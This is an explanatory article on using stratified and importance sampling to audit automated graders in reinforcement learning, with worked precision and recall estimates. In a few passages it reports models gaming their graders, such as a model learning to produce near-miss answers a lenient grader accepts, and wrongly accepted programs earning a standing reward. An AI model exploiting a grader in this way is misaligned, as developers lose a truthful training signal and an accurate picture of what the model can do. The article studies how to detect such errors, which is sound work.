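# Stratified and Importance Sampling for Auditing Automated Graders

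## What an audit of a grader measures

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For language models, the score often comes from an automated grader, also called a verifier, which accepts or rejects each output without a person reading it. The grader may run unit tests on code, compare a mathematical answer with an answer key, or be a second language model. Every grader makes some mistakes, and an audit estimates how many by comparing a sample of the grader's decisions with a more trustworthy and more expensive judgement. Stratified sampling and importance sampling are techniques for choosing that sample well, and they matter most when the grader accepts almost everything or almost nothing.

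### From a verdict to a reward

The grader's decision on one output is its verdict. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an accepted output usually earns a reward of 1 and a rejected output earns 0. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader error, set out what happens next under GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training algorithm. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, the grader gives answer *i* a reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each answer:

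*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the grader accepts two answers out of eight. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected answer about −0.58. The update makes the two accepted answers more likely and the other six less likely. If the grader accepts all eight or none, the standard deviation is zero, and a tiny constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero. Every advantage is then zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to learning.

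This calculation ignores correctness, so if one of the two accepted answers is wrong, it still gets +1.73. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, found errors in both directions in SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks built from GitHub issues and graded by hidden tests. One patch to the data library pandas passed every test although it ignored a parameter it should have respected. In another task, a test relied on a private method that the issue never names, so the tests could reject a sound fix organised differently. These errors do not average out over many attempts, because the same tests give the same wrong result each time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a persistent wrong acceptance as a standing reward for one specific wrong program.

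A training log records prompts, outputs and verdicts, so a wrong output that the grader accepted looks the same as a correct one. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no analysis of the log alone can tell whether such errors exist. Checking the grader against its own answer key is not enough either. Collections like SWE-Gym admit a task once the reference fix passes the tests and the original code fails them. Zhang and colleagues point out that this shows a model can earn the reward, but not that every correct fix earns it or that only correct fixes do.

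Evidence of a wrong verdict therefore has to come from outside the grader: from a person who reads the output, a stronger model, a longer test suite, or a script that makes the faulty program misbehave. Such a judgement is called an audit label. The better check usually cannot replace the grader because, as Egashira, Vero and colleagues explain in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), it is often too expensive or technically infeasible to run during training. The auditor also has to decide in advance what "correct" means. Gupta and Joshi note that if the designer wants valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps counts as a wrong acceptance.

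### The two-by-two table

Take as a running example an invented log of 100,000 outputs, frozen so that neither the model nor the grader changes during the audit. The grader accepted 5,000 of them. Suppose for the moment that a perfect judge has labelled the whole log, so that the true counts are available:

| | Correct output | Wrong output | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grader accepts | 4,000 (true positives) | 1,000 (false positives) | 5,000 |
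| Grader rejects | 1,900 (false negatives) | 93,100 (true negatives) | 95,000 |
| Total | 5,900 | 94,100 | 100,000 |

All the usual measures of a grader are ratios of cells in this table. They differ in what they divide by.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | In the example |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Precision | accepted and correct | all accepted outputs | 4,000 / 5,000 = 80% |
| Recall | accepted and correct | all correct outputs | 4,000 / 5,900 = 67.8% |
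| False positive rate | accepted but wrong | all wrong outputs | 1,000 / 94,100 = 1.1% |
| False negative rate | rejected but correct | all correct outputs | 1,900 / 5,900 = 32.2% |
| Accuracy | all right verdicts | all outputs | 97,100 / 100,000 = 97.1% |

Recall and the false negative rate always add up to 100%. Precision and the false positive rate have no such fixed relation, and they are easy to confuse. This grader's 1,000 false positives are 1.1% of the 94,100 wrong outputs but 20% of the 5,000 accepted outputs. Someone who confuses the two measures could take the 1.1% false positive rate to mean that only about one accepted output in a hundred is wrong.

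Recall is the average reward of correct outputs, here 0.678, and the false positive rate is the average reward of wrong outputs, here 0.011. The difference, 0.667, is Youden's index. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if errors are random within each group, the index measures how much of the learning signal remains. Real errors are often not random, which is one reason to look at the separate rates as well as the index.

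Accuracy is nearly useless here. A grader that rejected every output would be right about all 94,100 wrong ones and score 94.1%, only three points below the grader in the example, while giving the model no reward. Its false positive rate would be a perfect 0%, but its recall would also be 0%, and its precision would be undefined (0 divided by 0). Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, sensibly reports a rate as "N/A" when its denominator is zero. On a log of easy tasks, where most outputs are correct, a grader that accepts everything would have high accuracy. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, similarly warns that two graders that pass every submission agree 100% of the time but detect no errors.

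Published error figures need the same care because their denominators differ. In the example, the 1,900 wrongly rejected outputs make up 32.2% of correct outputs, 2.0% of rejected outputs and 1.9% of all outputs, and writers have used "false negatives" for all three kinds of share. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) judged 87,000 of the 226,000 answers rejected by a rule-based mathematics grader (38.5%) to be correct. That is a share of rejected outputs, although their abstract describes it as a share of model-generated responses. Calculating the false negative rate would also require the number of correct answers that the grader accepted. Cai and colleagues report 10.4% false negatives for a rule-based grader, meaning 52 of all 500 answers, but the share of correct answers would be higher. Zhang and colleagues report that 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged contain a test that rejects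 some correct fix, which does not imply that the tests reject 55% of correct fixes. Jarmak treats a defect as the positive case, so her "false positive" is a good output that the grader flags.

Precision also depends on how good the model is. If the example grader's recall and false positive rate stay fixed, its precision rises from 80% to 98.5% when half of the 100,000 outputs are correct, and falls to about 27% when only 590 are. Recall and the false positive rate can also change during training. In one arithmetic experiment, Egashira and colleagues used a grader that accepted near misses, and the model learned to produce them until the false positive rate was close to 100% by about step 50. An audit result therefore describes one grader on one set of outputs, and freezing the log keeps that set fixed while the auditor works.

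### Free verdicts and scarce audit labels

The perfect judge of the previous paragraphs does not exist in practice. An auditor starts with less, though not with nothing. The grader has already given a verdict on every output, at no further cost, so the row totals in the table are exact: 5,000 accepted and 95,000 rejected, a pass rate (the share of outputs that the grader accepts) of 5%. What the auditor lacks is the split inside each row. Two numbers would fill the whole table, namely how many accepted outputs are correct and how many rejected outputs are correct. Precision needs only the former. Recall needs both:

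recall = correct accepted / (correct accepted + correct rejected)

The grader rejects so many outputs that a small error in estimating the share of rejected outputs that are correct greatly changes the recall estimate. If 3% of the rejected outputs were correct instead of 2%, recall would be 58.4%; at 1% it would be 80.8%.

Each audit label takes money or time, and the audit budget is the number of labels the auditor can obtain. This number can be far smaller than the number of graded sessions. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an audit of training traces from 147 environments, with 10,000 to 100,000 sessions per round. Automatic checks ran over the records, but the auditors rebuilt and inspected the graded work for only the three highest-scoring sessions per environment, at most 441 a round. Inspecting these sessions is a sound way to catch a model exploiting a grader, but it cannot give an estimate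 of precision because they are not typical of the accepted sessions.

Cheaper labels let an audit cover more items on the same budget, but they add errors. Xu and colleagues had two language models reconsider the rejected answers and counted an answer as correct only if both agreed. They then checked 200 of the resulting cases by hand and confirmed 199. The SWE-Gym audit also used two families of language models, and it counted an error only when running code reproduced it. Two of its authors checked 105 items blind, and both upheld the audit on 33 of 45 flagged test requirements, which is reasonable agreement but far from certainty. An audit may also be unable to label some outputs. Among 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests, the SWE-Gym audit found 26.1% wrong and left another 37.3% undetermined. If its labels are taken at face value, precision on those patches is between 36.6%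 and 73.9%, and a larger sample would not narrow that range.

A larger sample does reduce the uncertainty that comes from which outputs happen to be drawn. In a random sample, chance alone decides which outputs the auditor checks, and the auditor knows each output's probability of selection. The simplest version, a uniform sample, gives every output the same probability. Suppose the auditor draws a uniform sample of 400 from the 5,000 accepted outputs. One draw might contain 316 correct outputs, for an estimated precision of 79%, and another might contain 328, for 82%. The standard error is the typical distance between such estimates and the true value, here about 2 percentage points. It measures only the variation from sampling, so an estimate can have a small standard error and still be wrong if the judge who labels the sample is biased.

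A stratum is a group of outputs that the auditor defines before auditing and samples separately. The definition can use only facts known for every output, such as the verdict, the task, or the length of the answer. Accepted and rejected outputs are an obvious pair of strata, since every output already has a verdict and auditing each group answers a different question. Jarmak gives another example, a stream of 950 routine passes, 30 borderline cases and 20 clear defects, from which an auditor might take 40 of each if the stream is long enough to supply them. The groups' proportions in such a sample differ from those in the stream, so before combining the groups the auditor must weight each audited output by the number of outputs it represents, which is its Horvitz–Thompson weight.

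### Why pass rates are often far from half

A 5% pass rate is realistic. Early in training, the grader rejects nearly every attempt at the many tasks the model can't yet solve. Later, it accepts nearly every attempt at the tasks the model has mastered. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, reports results from running a model four times on programming tasks that had not yet been screened for difficulty. The model never solved 72.7% of the tasks, always solved 13.4%, and solved the remaining 13.9% in one to three of the four runs, so the overall pass rate must lie between roughly 17% and 24%.

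Pass rates can be more extreme at the start of training. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that, on 20 agent tasks chosen for their difficulty, the untrained model failed all three attempts at 17. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026), 40 of 128 tasks had no successes in 64 initial trials each, while the 38 tasks with the highest initial success reached 94.1% after training. One training run can therefore include tasks at both extremes, and its overall pass rate may look moderate even though few tasks have a pass rate near half.

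Before training, developers often remove tasks that a model solves on every attempt or on none. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), for example, dropped every task that its model solved in four runs out of four. This filtering becomes less effective as training continues. *LEGO-RL* trained only on tasks that the screening model had solved in one, two or three of four attempts, yet in one of its training runs the share of groups in which all eight attempts received the same verdict rose from 44.7% in the first pass over the data to 51.4% in the last. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a similar rise on a mathematics dataset, from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, attributes the rise to the all-or-nothing reward, under which an improving model comes to solve easy prompts on every attempt while still failing hard ones on every attempt,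 leaving fewer prompts with mixed results.

A very low pass rate can also be partly due to an overly strict grader. Zhang and colleagues drew their original training tasks from a pool of SWE-Gym tasks already screened to remove unusable tasks, duplicates and underspecified issues, among others. Their model still failed 54% of the tasks in that pool in all eight attempts. In a sample of the original tasks, 74% of those it never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Xu and colleagues found the same problem in mathematics. Early in training, the grader marked half of the prompts as having no correct answer, while their relabelling put the share at 35%. A weak model and an overly strict grader both produce long runs of rejections in the log, so telling them apart requires audit labels for some of the rejected attempts.

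## Why a uniform sample gives poor estimates when pass rates are skewed

A uniform sample contains accepted and rejected outputs in about the same proportions as the log it comes from. In the running example, the grader accepted 5% of the outputs, so about 5% of the auditor's labels fall on accepted outputs, regardless of sample size. Precision depends only on accepted outputs, so an auditor who labels 400 outputs estimates it from about 20 of them.

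### The standard errors of precision and recall

Suppose the auditor draws *n* outputs uniformly, and the grader had accepted *m* of them. The estimate of precision is the share of these *m* outputs that are correct. Each one is a random draw from all the accepted outputs, so it has probability *P*, the true precision, of being correct. The average of *m* such yes-or-no draws has variance *P*(1 − *P*)/*m*, and the standard error is the square root of the variance. On average *m* equals *n* × pass rate, which gives

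standard error of precision = √[ *P*(1 − *P*) / (*n* × pass rate) ]

For recall, only correct outputs count. A uniform sample contains on average *n* × (share of correct outputs) of them, and each has probability *R*, the true recall, of having been accepted:

standard error of recall = √[ *R*(1 − *R*) / (*n* × share of correct outputs) ]

The numerators can't exceed 0.25, so large standard errors come from small denominators. Attempts at the same task often share the same grading error, but the formulas still hold because the randomness comes from the auditor's draw. These shared errors would matter if the auditor wanted to generalise to tasks outside the log.

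With 400 labels, the sample contains on average 20 accepted outputs, of which 16 are correct, and 380 rejected outputs, of which about 8 are correct. The standard error of precision is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or 8.9 percentage points. Recall is estimated from an average of 23.6 correct outputs, and its standard error is √(0.678 × 0.322 / 23.6), or 9.6 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so in a typical audit the interval for precision would run from roughly 62% to 98%. The share of rewards going to wrong outputs could then be anywhere from about 2% to 38%.

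A few labels can change the recall estimate substantially because each label in this sample represents 250 outputs. Suppose the auditor finds the expected 16 correct outputs among the accepted ones. If the auditor finds 5 correct outputs among the rejected ones, the recall estimate is 16/21, or 76%. If the auditor finds 10, it is 16/26, or 62%. Both 5 and 10 are within one standard deviation of the expected 7.6.

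The number of accepted outputs in the sample varies too. It falls between 12 and 28 in about 95% of samples, and the standard error of precision is 11.5 points with 12 accepted outputs and 7.6 points with 28. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) warns that with skewed data and very few labels, a simple random sample may contain only one class. A similar problem can arise in the example, where an auditor with 100 labels has a 37% chance of drawing no wrongly accepted outputs and would then estimate precision at 100%. With 400 labels the chance is still about 2%. The formula gives a standard error of zero for an estimate of 100%, so the auditor would report high confidence in an estimate that is too high.

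### Why accuracy is cheap to estimate and recall is not

The derivation above treats the number of useful labels as fixed at its average. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) reaches the same result for recall without that shortcut, and its argument also explains why the difficulty depends on the measure. It writes recall as the share of all outputs that are both accepted and correct, divided by the share that are correct, ε. Both shares are averages, which are easy to analyse, and in a large sample the error of their ratio is approximately a linear function of their own errors. This approximation is called the delta method.

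For recall it works out as follows. Each sampled output contributes one term to the error:

- a wrong output contributes 0;
- a correct output that the grader accepted contributes (1 − *R*)/ε;
- a correct output that the grader rejected contributes −*R*/ε.

These contributions average to zero over the log. Their variance is ε[*R*(1 − *R*)² + (1 − *R*)*R*²]/ε², which simplifies to *R*(1 − *R*)/ε. Averaging over *n* independent draws divides this variance by *n*, so the variance of the recall estimate is *R*(1 − *R*)/(*n*ε), the square of the formula above. The same steps with the pass rate in place of ε give the variance for precision.

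Accuracy is an average over all outputs, so if *G* is the true accuracy, the variance of its estimate is *G*(1 − *G*)/*n*, with no ε in the denominator. With 400 labels, the standard error of accuracy is therefore at most 2.5 points, however rare correct outputs are. In the example it is 0.8 points. The standard error of recall has no such limit. If only one output in a thousand were correct, about two-thirds of samples of 400 would contain no correct outputs, and recall would be undefined in those samples.

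Marchant and Rubinstein explain that uniform sampling works well for measures that depend on common kinds of item and badly for those that depend on rare kinds. Accuracy in the example is easy to estimate because it depends mostly on the 93,100 wrong outputs that the grader correctly rejected. For measures that depend on rare kinds, Marchant and Rubinstein propose an adaptive form of importance sampling, which a later section covers.

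A small standard error can be misleading when the quantity being estimated is also small. In the example, the false positive rate is 1.1%, and 400 uniform labels estimate it with a standard error of 0.5 points. That is much smaller than the 8.9-point standard error for precision, but it is about half the false positive rate. If the other counts stay fixed, a false positive rate one standard error lower would mean a precision of 89%, and one standard error higher would mean 73%.

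*Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai et al., 2021) studied image classification for categories that make up 0.1% of a dataset or less. It used random subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to estimate F1, a score that combines precision and recall, for each of 1,000 categories. With 50,000 randomly chosen images, the variance of the estimate was 0.003, a standard error of about 5.5 points. The estimate was this imprecise because each category had only about 50 images in the sample.

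### How many labels a target requires

Rearranging the formulas gives the number of labels needed for a chosen precision of the estimate. For a 95% interval that extends *L* on either side of the estimate, the auditor needs

*n* = 1.96² × *P*(1 − *P*) / (*L*² × pass rate)

uniform labels. To estimate the example grader's precision to within 5 points, this comes to about 4,900. Only about 246 of those labels would fall on accepted outputs, and the other 4,650 or so would add nothing to the estimate. If the auditor drew only accepted outputs, 246 labels would be enough. (Drawing without replacement from a log of this size lowers both figures by about 5%, which the formula ignores.) Halving the interval quadruples the number of labels, and so does dividing the pass rate by four.

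Estimating recall to within 5 points takes about 5,700 labels if outputs are sampled uniformly, and about 335 of those outputs would be correct. The auditor has no equally simple way to reduce the number of labels here, because nobody knows in advance which outputs are correct.

Medical researchers use the same formula when they evaluate diagnostic tests. A test's sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the test detects, so it corresponds to recall, and the disease's prevalence corresponds to the share of correct outputs. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* (Malhotra and Indrayan, 2010) uses a version that Buderer published in 1996. For an expected sensitivity of 80%, a margin of 3 points and a prevalence of 20%, it gives a sample size of 3,415 subjects. A table in *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* shows the effect of prevalence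 alone. At a sensitivity of 50% and a total interval width of 10 points, a study needs 8,040 subjects if 5% of them have the disease and 804 if half do.

Published tables also give slightly larger sample sizes than the simple formula. For a sensitivity of 80% and a confidence interval with a total width of 10 points, *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, which gives advice on evaluating tests for an inherited enzyme deficiency, recommends 264 true cases, while the formula gives 246. At a prevalence of 10%, finding 264 cases means testing 2,640 people. An auditor using the simple formula would need to allow for a few extra labels.

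Some auditors want only to rule out a high error rate, which takes fewer labels. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) calculated that a reviewer must read about 75 AI agent transcripts without finding a violation to conclude that fewer than 5% contain one, assuming a human reviewer notices 80% of violations. By the same reasoning, concluding that fewer than 5% of acceptances are wrong requires about 75 accepted outputs with no detected error. At a 5% pass rate, a uniform sample would need about 1,500 labels to include that many accepted outputs.

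On hard tasks, the whole log may be too small for such a sample. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 dependent steps, and counted an attempt as solved only if it passed every step. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 18.5% of its attempts, which works out to 51 of 276. At that pass rate and a precision of 80%, the formula gives a sample size of about 1,330 uniform labels, nearly five times the number of attempts. An auditor interested in precision could instead check all 51 accepted attempts.

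### When the grader accepts almost everything

High pass rates make different measures hard to estimate. Consider a second invented log of 100,000 outputs, from a model that has mastered most of its tasks. The grader accepted 95,000 outputs, of which 7,600 are wrong, and rejected 5,000, of which 500 are correct. Precision is 92%, recall is 99.4%, and the false positive rate is 7,600/12,100, or 63%.

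A uniform sample of 400 now contains about 380 accepted outputs, so precision has a standard error of only 1.4 points. The false positive rate is estimated from only the 48 or so wrong outputs in the sample, so its standard error is 6.9 points. The table compares the two logs and gives the average number of labels that count towards each measure.

| Measure | 5% accepted: true value | Labels that count | Standard error (points) | 95% accepted: true value | Labels that count | Standard error (points) |
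|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Precision | 80% | 20 | 8.9 | 92% | 380 | 1.4 |
| Recall | 67.8% | 24 | 9.6 | 99.4% | 352 | 0.4 |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 376 | 0.5 | 62.8% | 48 | 6.9 |
| Accuracy | 97.1% | 400 | 0.8 | 91.9% | 400 | 1.4 |

A uniform sample gives a tight estimate of precision in the second log, but precision alone is misleading. Because 87.9% of all outputs are correct, a grader that accepted everything would have a precision of 87.9%, only about four points below this grader's. This grader's false positive rate is 63%, meaning it rewards 63% of wrong outputs, so training does little to discourage them. Estimating that rate to within 5 points would take about 3,000 uniform labels.

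Wrong rejections are also hard to study in this log. The sample contains about 20 rejected outputs, of which 2 are correct on average, and 13% of samples this size contain no correct rejected output. In that case the auditor would estimate recall at 100%, which is close to the true 99.4%, but would miss that one rejection in ten is a mistake.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) provides an example of a high pass rate. It asked language models to fix software issues and supply machine-checked proofs. In one setting with Claude Opus 4.8, tests accepted 421 of 500 submissions, or 84.2%. An adversarial check then searched the accepted submissions for violations of a formal specification and mechanically confirmed them in 122. Inconclusive searches counted as passes, so the precision of the tests was at most 71%. The check covered every accepted submission, which removes sampling error, but it never ran on the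 79 rejected ones. The false positive rate was at least 61%, because even if all 79 rejected submissions were wrong, the tests accepted 122 of 201 wrong submissions. If the other 299 accepted submissions were all correct, recall was between 79% and 100%, depending on how many rejected submissions were correct.

### When a uniform sample is good enough

A uniform sample is adequate when the pass rate and the share of correct outputs are both well away from 0% and 100%. If the grader accepts half of the outputs and its precision is 80%, 400 labels estimate that precision with a standard error of 2.8 points, and about 490 labels give a 95% interval of 5 points either way. At a pass rate of 20%, the standard error with 400 labels is 4.5 points, which may still be enough to decide whether a grader needs repair. In Marchant and Rubinstein's experiments, uniform sampling was also competitive when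 neither class was much rarer than the other. With uniform sampling, the auditor also doesn't have to decide in advance which measure matters most.

A uniform sample is also adequate for estimating how often the grader and the trusted judge agree overall, but it may not be adequate for estimating agreement within individual groups of outputs. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) checked an automatic scorer that flags unsupported claims in chatbot responses. The audit covered 288 responses, 48 under each of six prompts. Its reference labels came from a language model, so it measured agreement with that model and not with people. The scorer and the reference agreed on 92.4% of the responses, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

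The figures for individual prompts were far less certain. Under one prompt the scorer flagged only 8 responses, and the reference model agreed with 7 of those flags, so precision was 87.5%, with a 95% interval from 53% to 98%. False positive rates ranged from 2.6% under that prompt to 33.3% under another, but each was calculated from only 20 to 38 responses, and a statistical test did not establish that the rates differed. Crayton calculated that detecting a 10-point difference between two prompts with false positive rates around 20% to 30% would take 292 responses without an unsupported claim under each prompt.

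The same problem occurs for individual tasks in a training log. If 400 uniformly sampled labels are spread over 100 tasks, each task gets about 4, and most samples of 4 from a task with a 5% pass rate contain no accepted output.

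## Sampling accepted and rejected outputs separately, then reweighting

Because the grader has already accepted or rejected every output, an auditor can treat the accepted and rejected outputs as two strata and choose how many to label from each, rather than leaving the split to chance. If the auditor samples the strata at different rates, weighting each label corrects for the difference.

### The procedure

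The audit takes six steps:

1. Freeze the log, along with the version of the grader that produced its verdicts.
2. Split the outputs by verdict and count each part. The running example has 5,000 accepted and 95,000 rejected outputs.
3. Draw a random sample from each part, giving every output in that part the same chance of selection.
4. Shuffle the two samples together and label every output without seeing its verdict.
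5. Give each labelled output a weight, equal to the size of its part divided by the number of labels spent on that part.
6. Use the weights to estimate how many accepted outputs and how many rejected outputs in the whole log are correct, then calculate precision and recall from those totals.

A few hundred labels can describe 100,000 outputs because the labeled outputs are drawn at random. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, a study of audits of language model answers, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) calculate what the labels would establish without random sampling. Suppose an auditor labels 400 outputs of the example log and finds 164 correct. The other 99,600 could all be wrong or all be correct, so the share of correct outputs could be anything from 0.2% to 99.8%. The range narrows only because a random sample resembles, on average, the outputs that the auditor didn't label.

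The method works even if the grader is inaccurate. Choi and colleagues group answers by the model's stated confidence, and they point out that the estimate stays valid even if that confidence is unreliable, because it is used only to sort the answers. The same is true when the grader's verdicts define the groups.

Labelling blind matters because a labeller who knows the grader's verdict may lean towards it, which would make the grader look better than it is. *Governance by Evidence* (2025), an audit of an automated pipeline that looks for legally regulated variables in published prediction models, showed its reviewer the source text but not the pipeline's labels or its reasons for them. Shuffling the accepted and rejected outputs together helps keep the labeller blind. If the 200 accepted outputs came in one batch and the 200 rejected outputs in another, the labeller could soon infer the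 verdicts, because 80% of the first batch would be correct and only 2% of the second.

### Why the weights give the right totals

The weights come from a formula that Horvitz and Thompson (1952) proposed in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. It estimates a total over a whole population from a sample in which some items were more likely to appear than others. Let *y<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if output *i* has the property that the auditor wants to count, such as being accepted and correct, and 0 if it doesn't. Let *π<sub>i</sub>* be the output's inclusion probability, the known chance that the auditor selects it. The estimate is

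estimated total = sum over audited outputs of *y<sub>i</sub>* / *π<sub>i</sub>*

An output with a 4% chance of selection therefore counts as 25 outputs. To see that the estimate is right on average, let *δ<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the auditor happens to draw output *i* and 0 otherwise. Then:

- estimated total = sum over all outputs of *δ<sub>i</sub>* × *y<sub>i</sub>* / *π<sub>i</sub>*
- average over all possible draws = sum over all outputs of *π<sub>i</sub>* × *y<sub>i</sub>* / *π<sub>i</sub>* = sum over all outputs of *y<sub>i</sub>*

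The second line follows because the average of *δ<sub>i</sub>* is *π<sub>i</sub>*, and that line is the true total. The argument fails if any output has an inclusion probability of zero, because the sum then omits that output. This is why an auditor who checks only accepted outputs can't estimate recall, no matter how many they label.

Within a stratum the formula becomes much simpler. If the auditor draws *n* outputs at random from a stratum of *N*, every output has inclusion probability *n*/*N* and weight *N*/*n*. Adding up the weights of the correct ones gives

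estimated number correct = (*N* / *n*) × (number correct in the sample) = *N* × (share correct in the sample)

This is the stratum size times the sample proportion. The chapter *Unequal probability sampling* similarly reduces the estimate for a simple random sample of a whole population to the population size times the sample mean.

### An audit with 200 labels on each side

Suppose the auditor of the example log labels 200 accepted and 200 rejected outputs. Each accepted label then has a weight of 5,000/200 = 25, and each rejected label a weight of 95,000/200 = 475. The weights of all 400 labels add up to 100,000, which is a useful check. An audit that happened to find exactly the average number of correct outputs in each part would look like this:

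| | Labels | Correct | Wrong | Weight | Estimated correct | Estimated wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grader accepts | 200 | 160 | 40 | 25 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Grader rejects | 200 | 4 | 196 | 475 | 1,900 | 93,100 |

The last two columns match the true table exactly, so they give a precision of 80% and a recall of 4,000/5,900, or 67.8%. An auditor who pooled the raw counts instead would find that the grader had accepted 160 of the 164 correct outputs and report a recall of 97.6%. Pooling gives all 164 equal weight, although each of the 4 correct rejected outputs represents 19 times as many outputs as each of the 160 accepted ones. It also gives a false positive rate of 40/236, or 16.9%, when the true rate is 1.1%, and puts the share of correct outputs at 41% instead of 5.9%.

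This error doesn't affect precision, which depends only on accepted outputs. These all have the same weight, 25, which cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Recall depends on both accepted and rejected outputs, so computing it requires the weights.

Pooling can also make recall look too low. *Dear Algo* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audits a language model at Meta that judges whether a post on the social network Threads matches what a user asked to see. The model had rated 32,526 of 48,876 posts Relevant, 14,138 Partial and 2,212 Irrelevant, and only a Relevant rating counted as acceptance. The audit sampled 90, 120 and 90 posts from these groups, so accepted posts made up two-thirds of the log but less than a third of the sample. Human raters judged 176 of the sampled posts relevant, and the model had accepted 84 of those. Pooled recall would be 48%, but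 weighting each group by its size in the log gives between 76% and 77%.

The weights no longer cancel for precision if the auditor divides the accepted outputs further and samples the divisions at different rates. In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) checked a detector that flags people who appear in both the test data and the training data of face recognition models. They divided its 510 flags into six bands by similarity score and inspected between 10 and 30 flags from each band. For 42 of the 100 inspected flags, the training image was too poor to judge. Among the other 58, the pooled precision was 69.0% and the weighted precision 69.2%, almost the same because most bands had similar precision. If the auditors had counted the 42 unclear cases as false flags, the pooled precision would have been 40% and the weighted precision about 51%. Most of the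 unclear cases fell in the two bands from which they had drawn the most flags.

### The standard errors of an equal split

With 200 labels on accepted outputs, the standard error of precision is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 points, compared with 8.9 points for a uniform sample of 400. A uniform sample would need 4,000 labels to reach 2.8 points.

Recall takes more work because it is a ratio of two estimates. Let *T* be the number of correct accepted outputs and *F* the number of correct rejected outputs, so that recall is *T*/(*T* + *F*). Suppose the auditor's estimate of *T* is off by a small amount Δ*T* and the estimate of *F* by Δ*F*. Differentiating the ratio shows that the resulting error in recall is approximately

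(*F* × Δ*T* − *T* × Δ*F*) / (*T* + *F*)²

The auditor draws the two samples independently, so their errors are unrelated and the variances add:

variance of recall ≈ [*F*² × Var(*T*) + *T*² × Var(*F*)] / (*T* + *F*)⁴

Webber (2012) derives this formula in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, a study of legal document search, where retrieved documents correspond to accepted outputs. He notes that an earlier method treated *T* and *T* + *F* as independent, which counted the error in *T* twice and overestimated the variance.

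The variance of each total comes from its own sample. For accepted outputs it is

Var(*T*) = *N*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*

where *N* is the number of accepted outputs, *n* the number of labels spent on them and *p* the share that are correct. The same formula with the rejected counts gives Var(*F*). (Drawing without replacement multiplies each variance by 1 − *n*/*N*, which changes little here.) In the example, the standard error of *T* is 141 outputs and that of *F* is 940.

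Dividing each standard error by its own total makes the result easier to read. With *R* for recall, the variance formula rearranges to

standard error of recall ≈ *R*(1 − *R*) × √[ (relative error of *T*)² + (relative error of *F*)² ]

The relative error of *T* is 141/4,000, or 3.5%, and that of *F* is 940/1,900, or 49.5%. Recall's standard error is therefore 0.678 × 0.322 × √(0.035² + 0.495²), or 10.8 percentage points. The rejected outputs contribute 99.5% of the variance.

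An equal split therefore estimates recall slightly less precisely than the uniform sample, which had a standard error of 9.6 points. The uniform sample put about 380 labels on rejected outputs and found about 8 correct ones on average, while the equal split puts only 200 there and finds about 4. Moving 180 labels to the accepted side greatly improves the estimate of *T*, but *T* was not the main source of error in recall. The best split depends on which measure the auditor cares about.

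### Reweighting a uniform sample

An auditor who already has a uniform sample can also use the known verdict counts. This is called post-stratification, because the auditor sorts the labels into strata after drawing the sample. The calculation is the same as before, except that the number of labels in each stratum depends on the draw.

A uniform sample of 400 contains 20 accepted outputs on average, but a particular sample might contain 26 accepted outputs, 21 of them correct, and 374 rejected outputs, 7 of them correct. The unweighted recall estimate is 21/28, or 75%. This is too high partly because the sample has too many accepted outputs, an excess the auditor can see from the log without any labels. Post-stratification weights each accepted output by 5,000/26, about 192, and each rejected output by 95,000/374, about 254. The estimated totals of correct outputs are then 4,038 accepted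 and 1,778 rejected, which gives a recall of 69.4%.

The improvement in a typical audit follows from the formula in the previous section. With 20 accepted and 380 rejected labels, the relative errors of *T* and *F* are 11.2% and 35.9%, so the standard error of recall is about 8.2 points instead of 9.6. Without the reweighting, the auditor would need about 550 uniform labels to do as well. The table compares the three approaches, each with 400 labels:

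| Standard error, in points | Uniform sample, unweighted | Uniform sample, reweighted | 200 accepted and 200 rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Precision | 8.9 | 8.9 | 2.8 |
| Recall | 9.6 | 8.2 | 10.8 |
| False positive rate | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

Post-stratification does not improve the precision estimate, because the weight of the accepted labels cancels, as before. The equal split reduces the standard error of the false positive rate by more than two-thirds, since this rate depends mainly on the number of wrong accepted outputs. For recall, comparing the equal split with the reweighted uniform sample is fairer and makes the equal split's disadvantage larger, at 10.8 points against 8.2.

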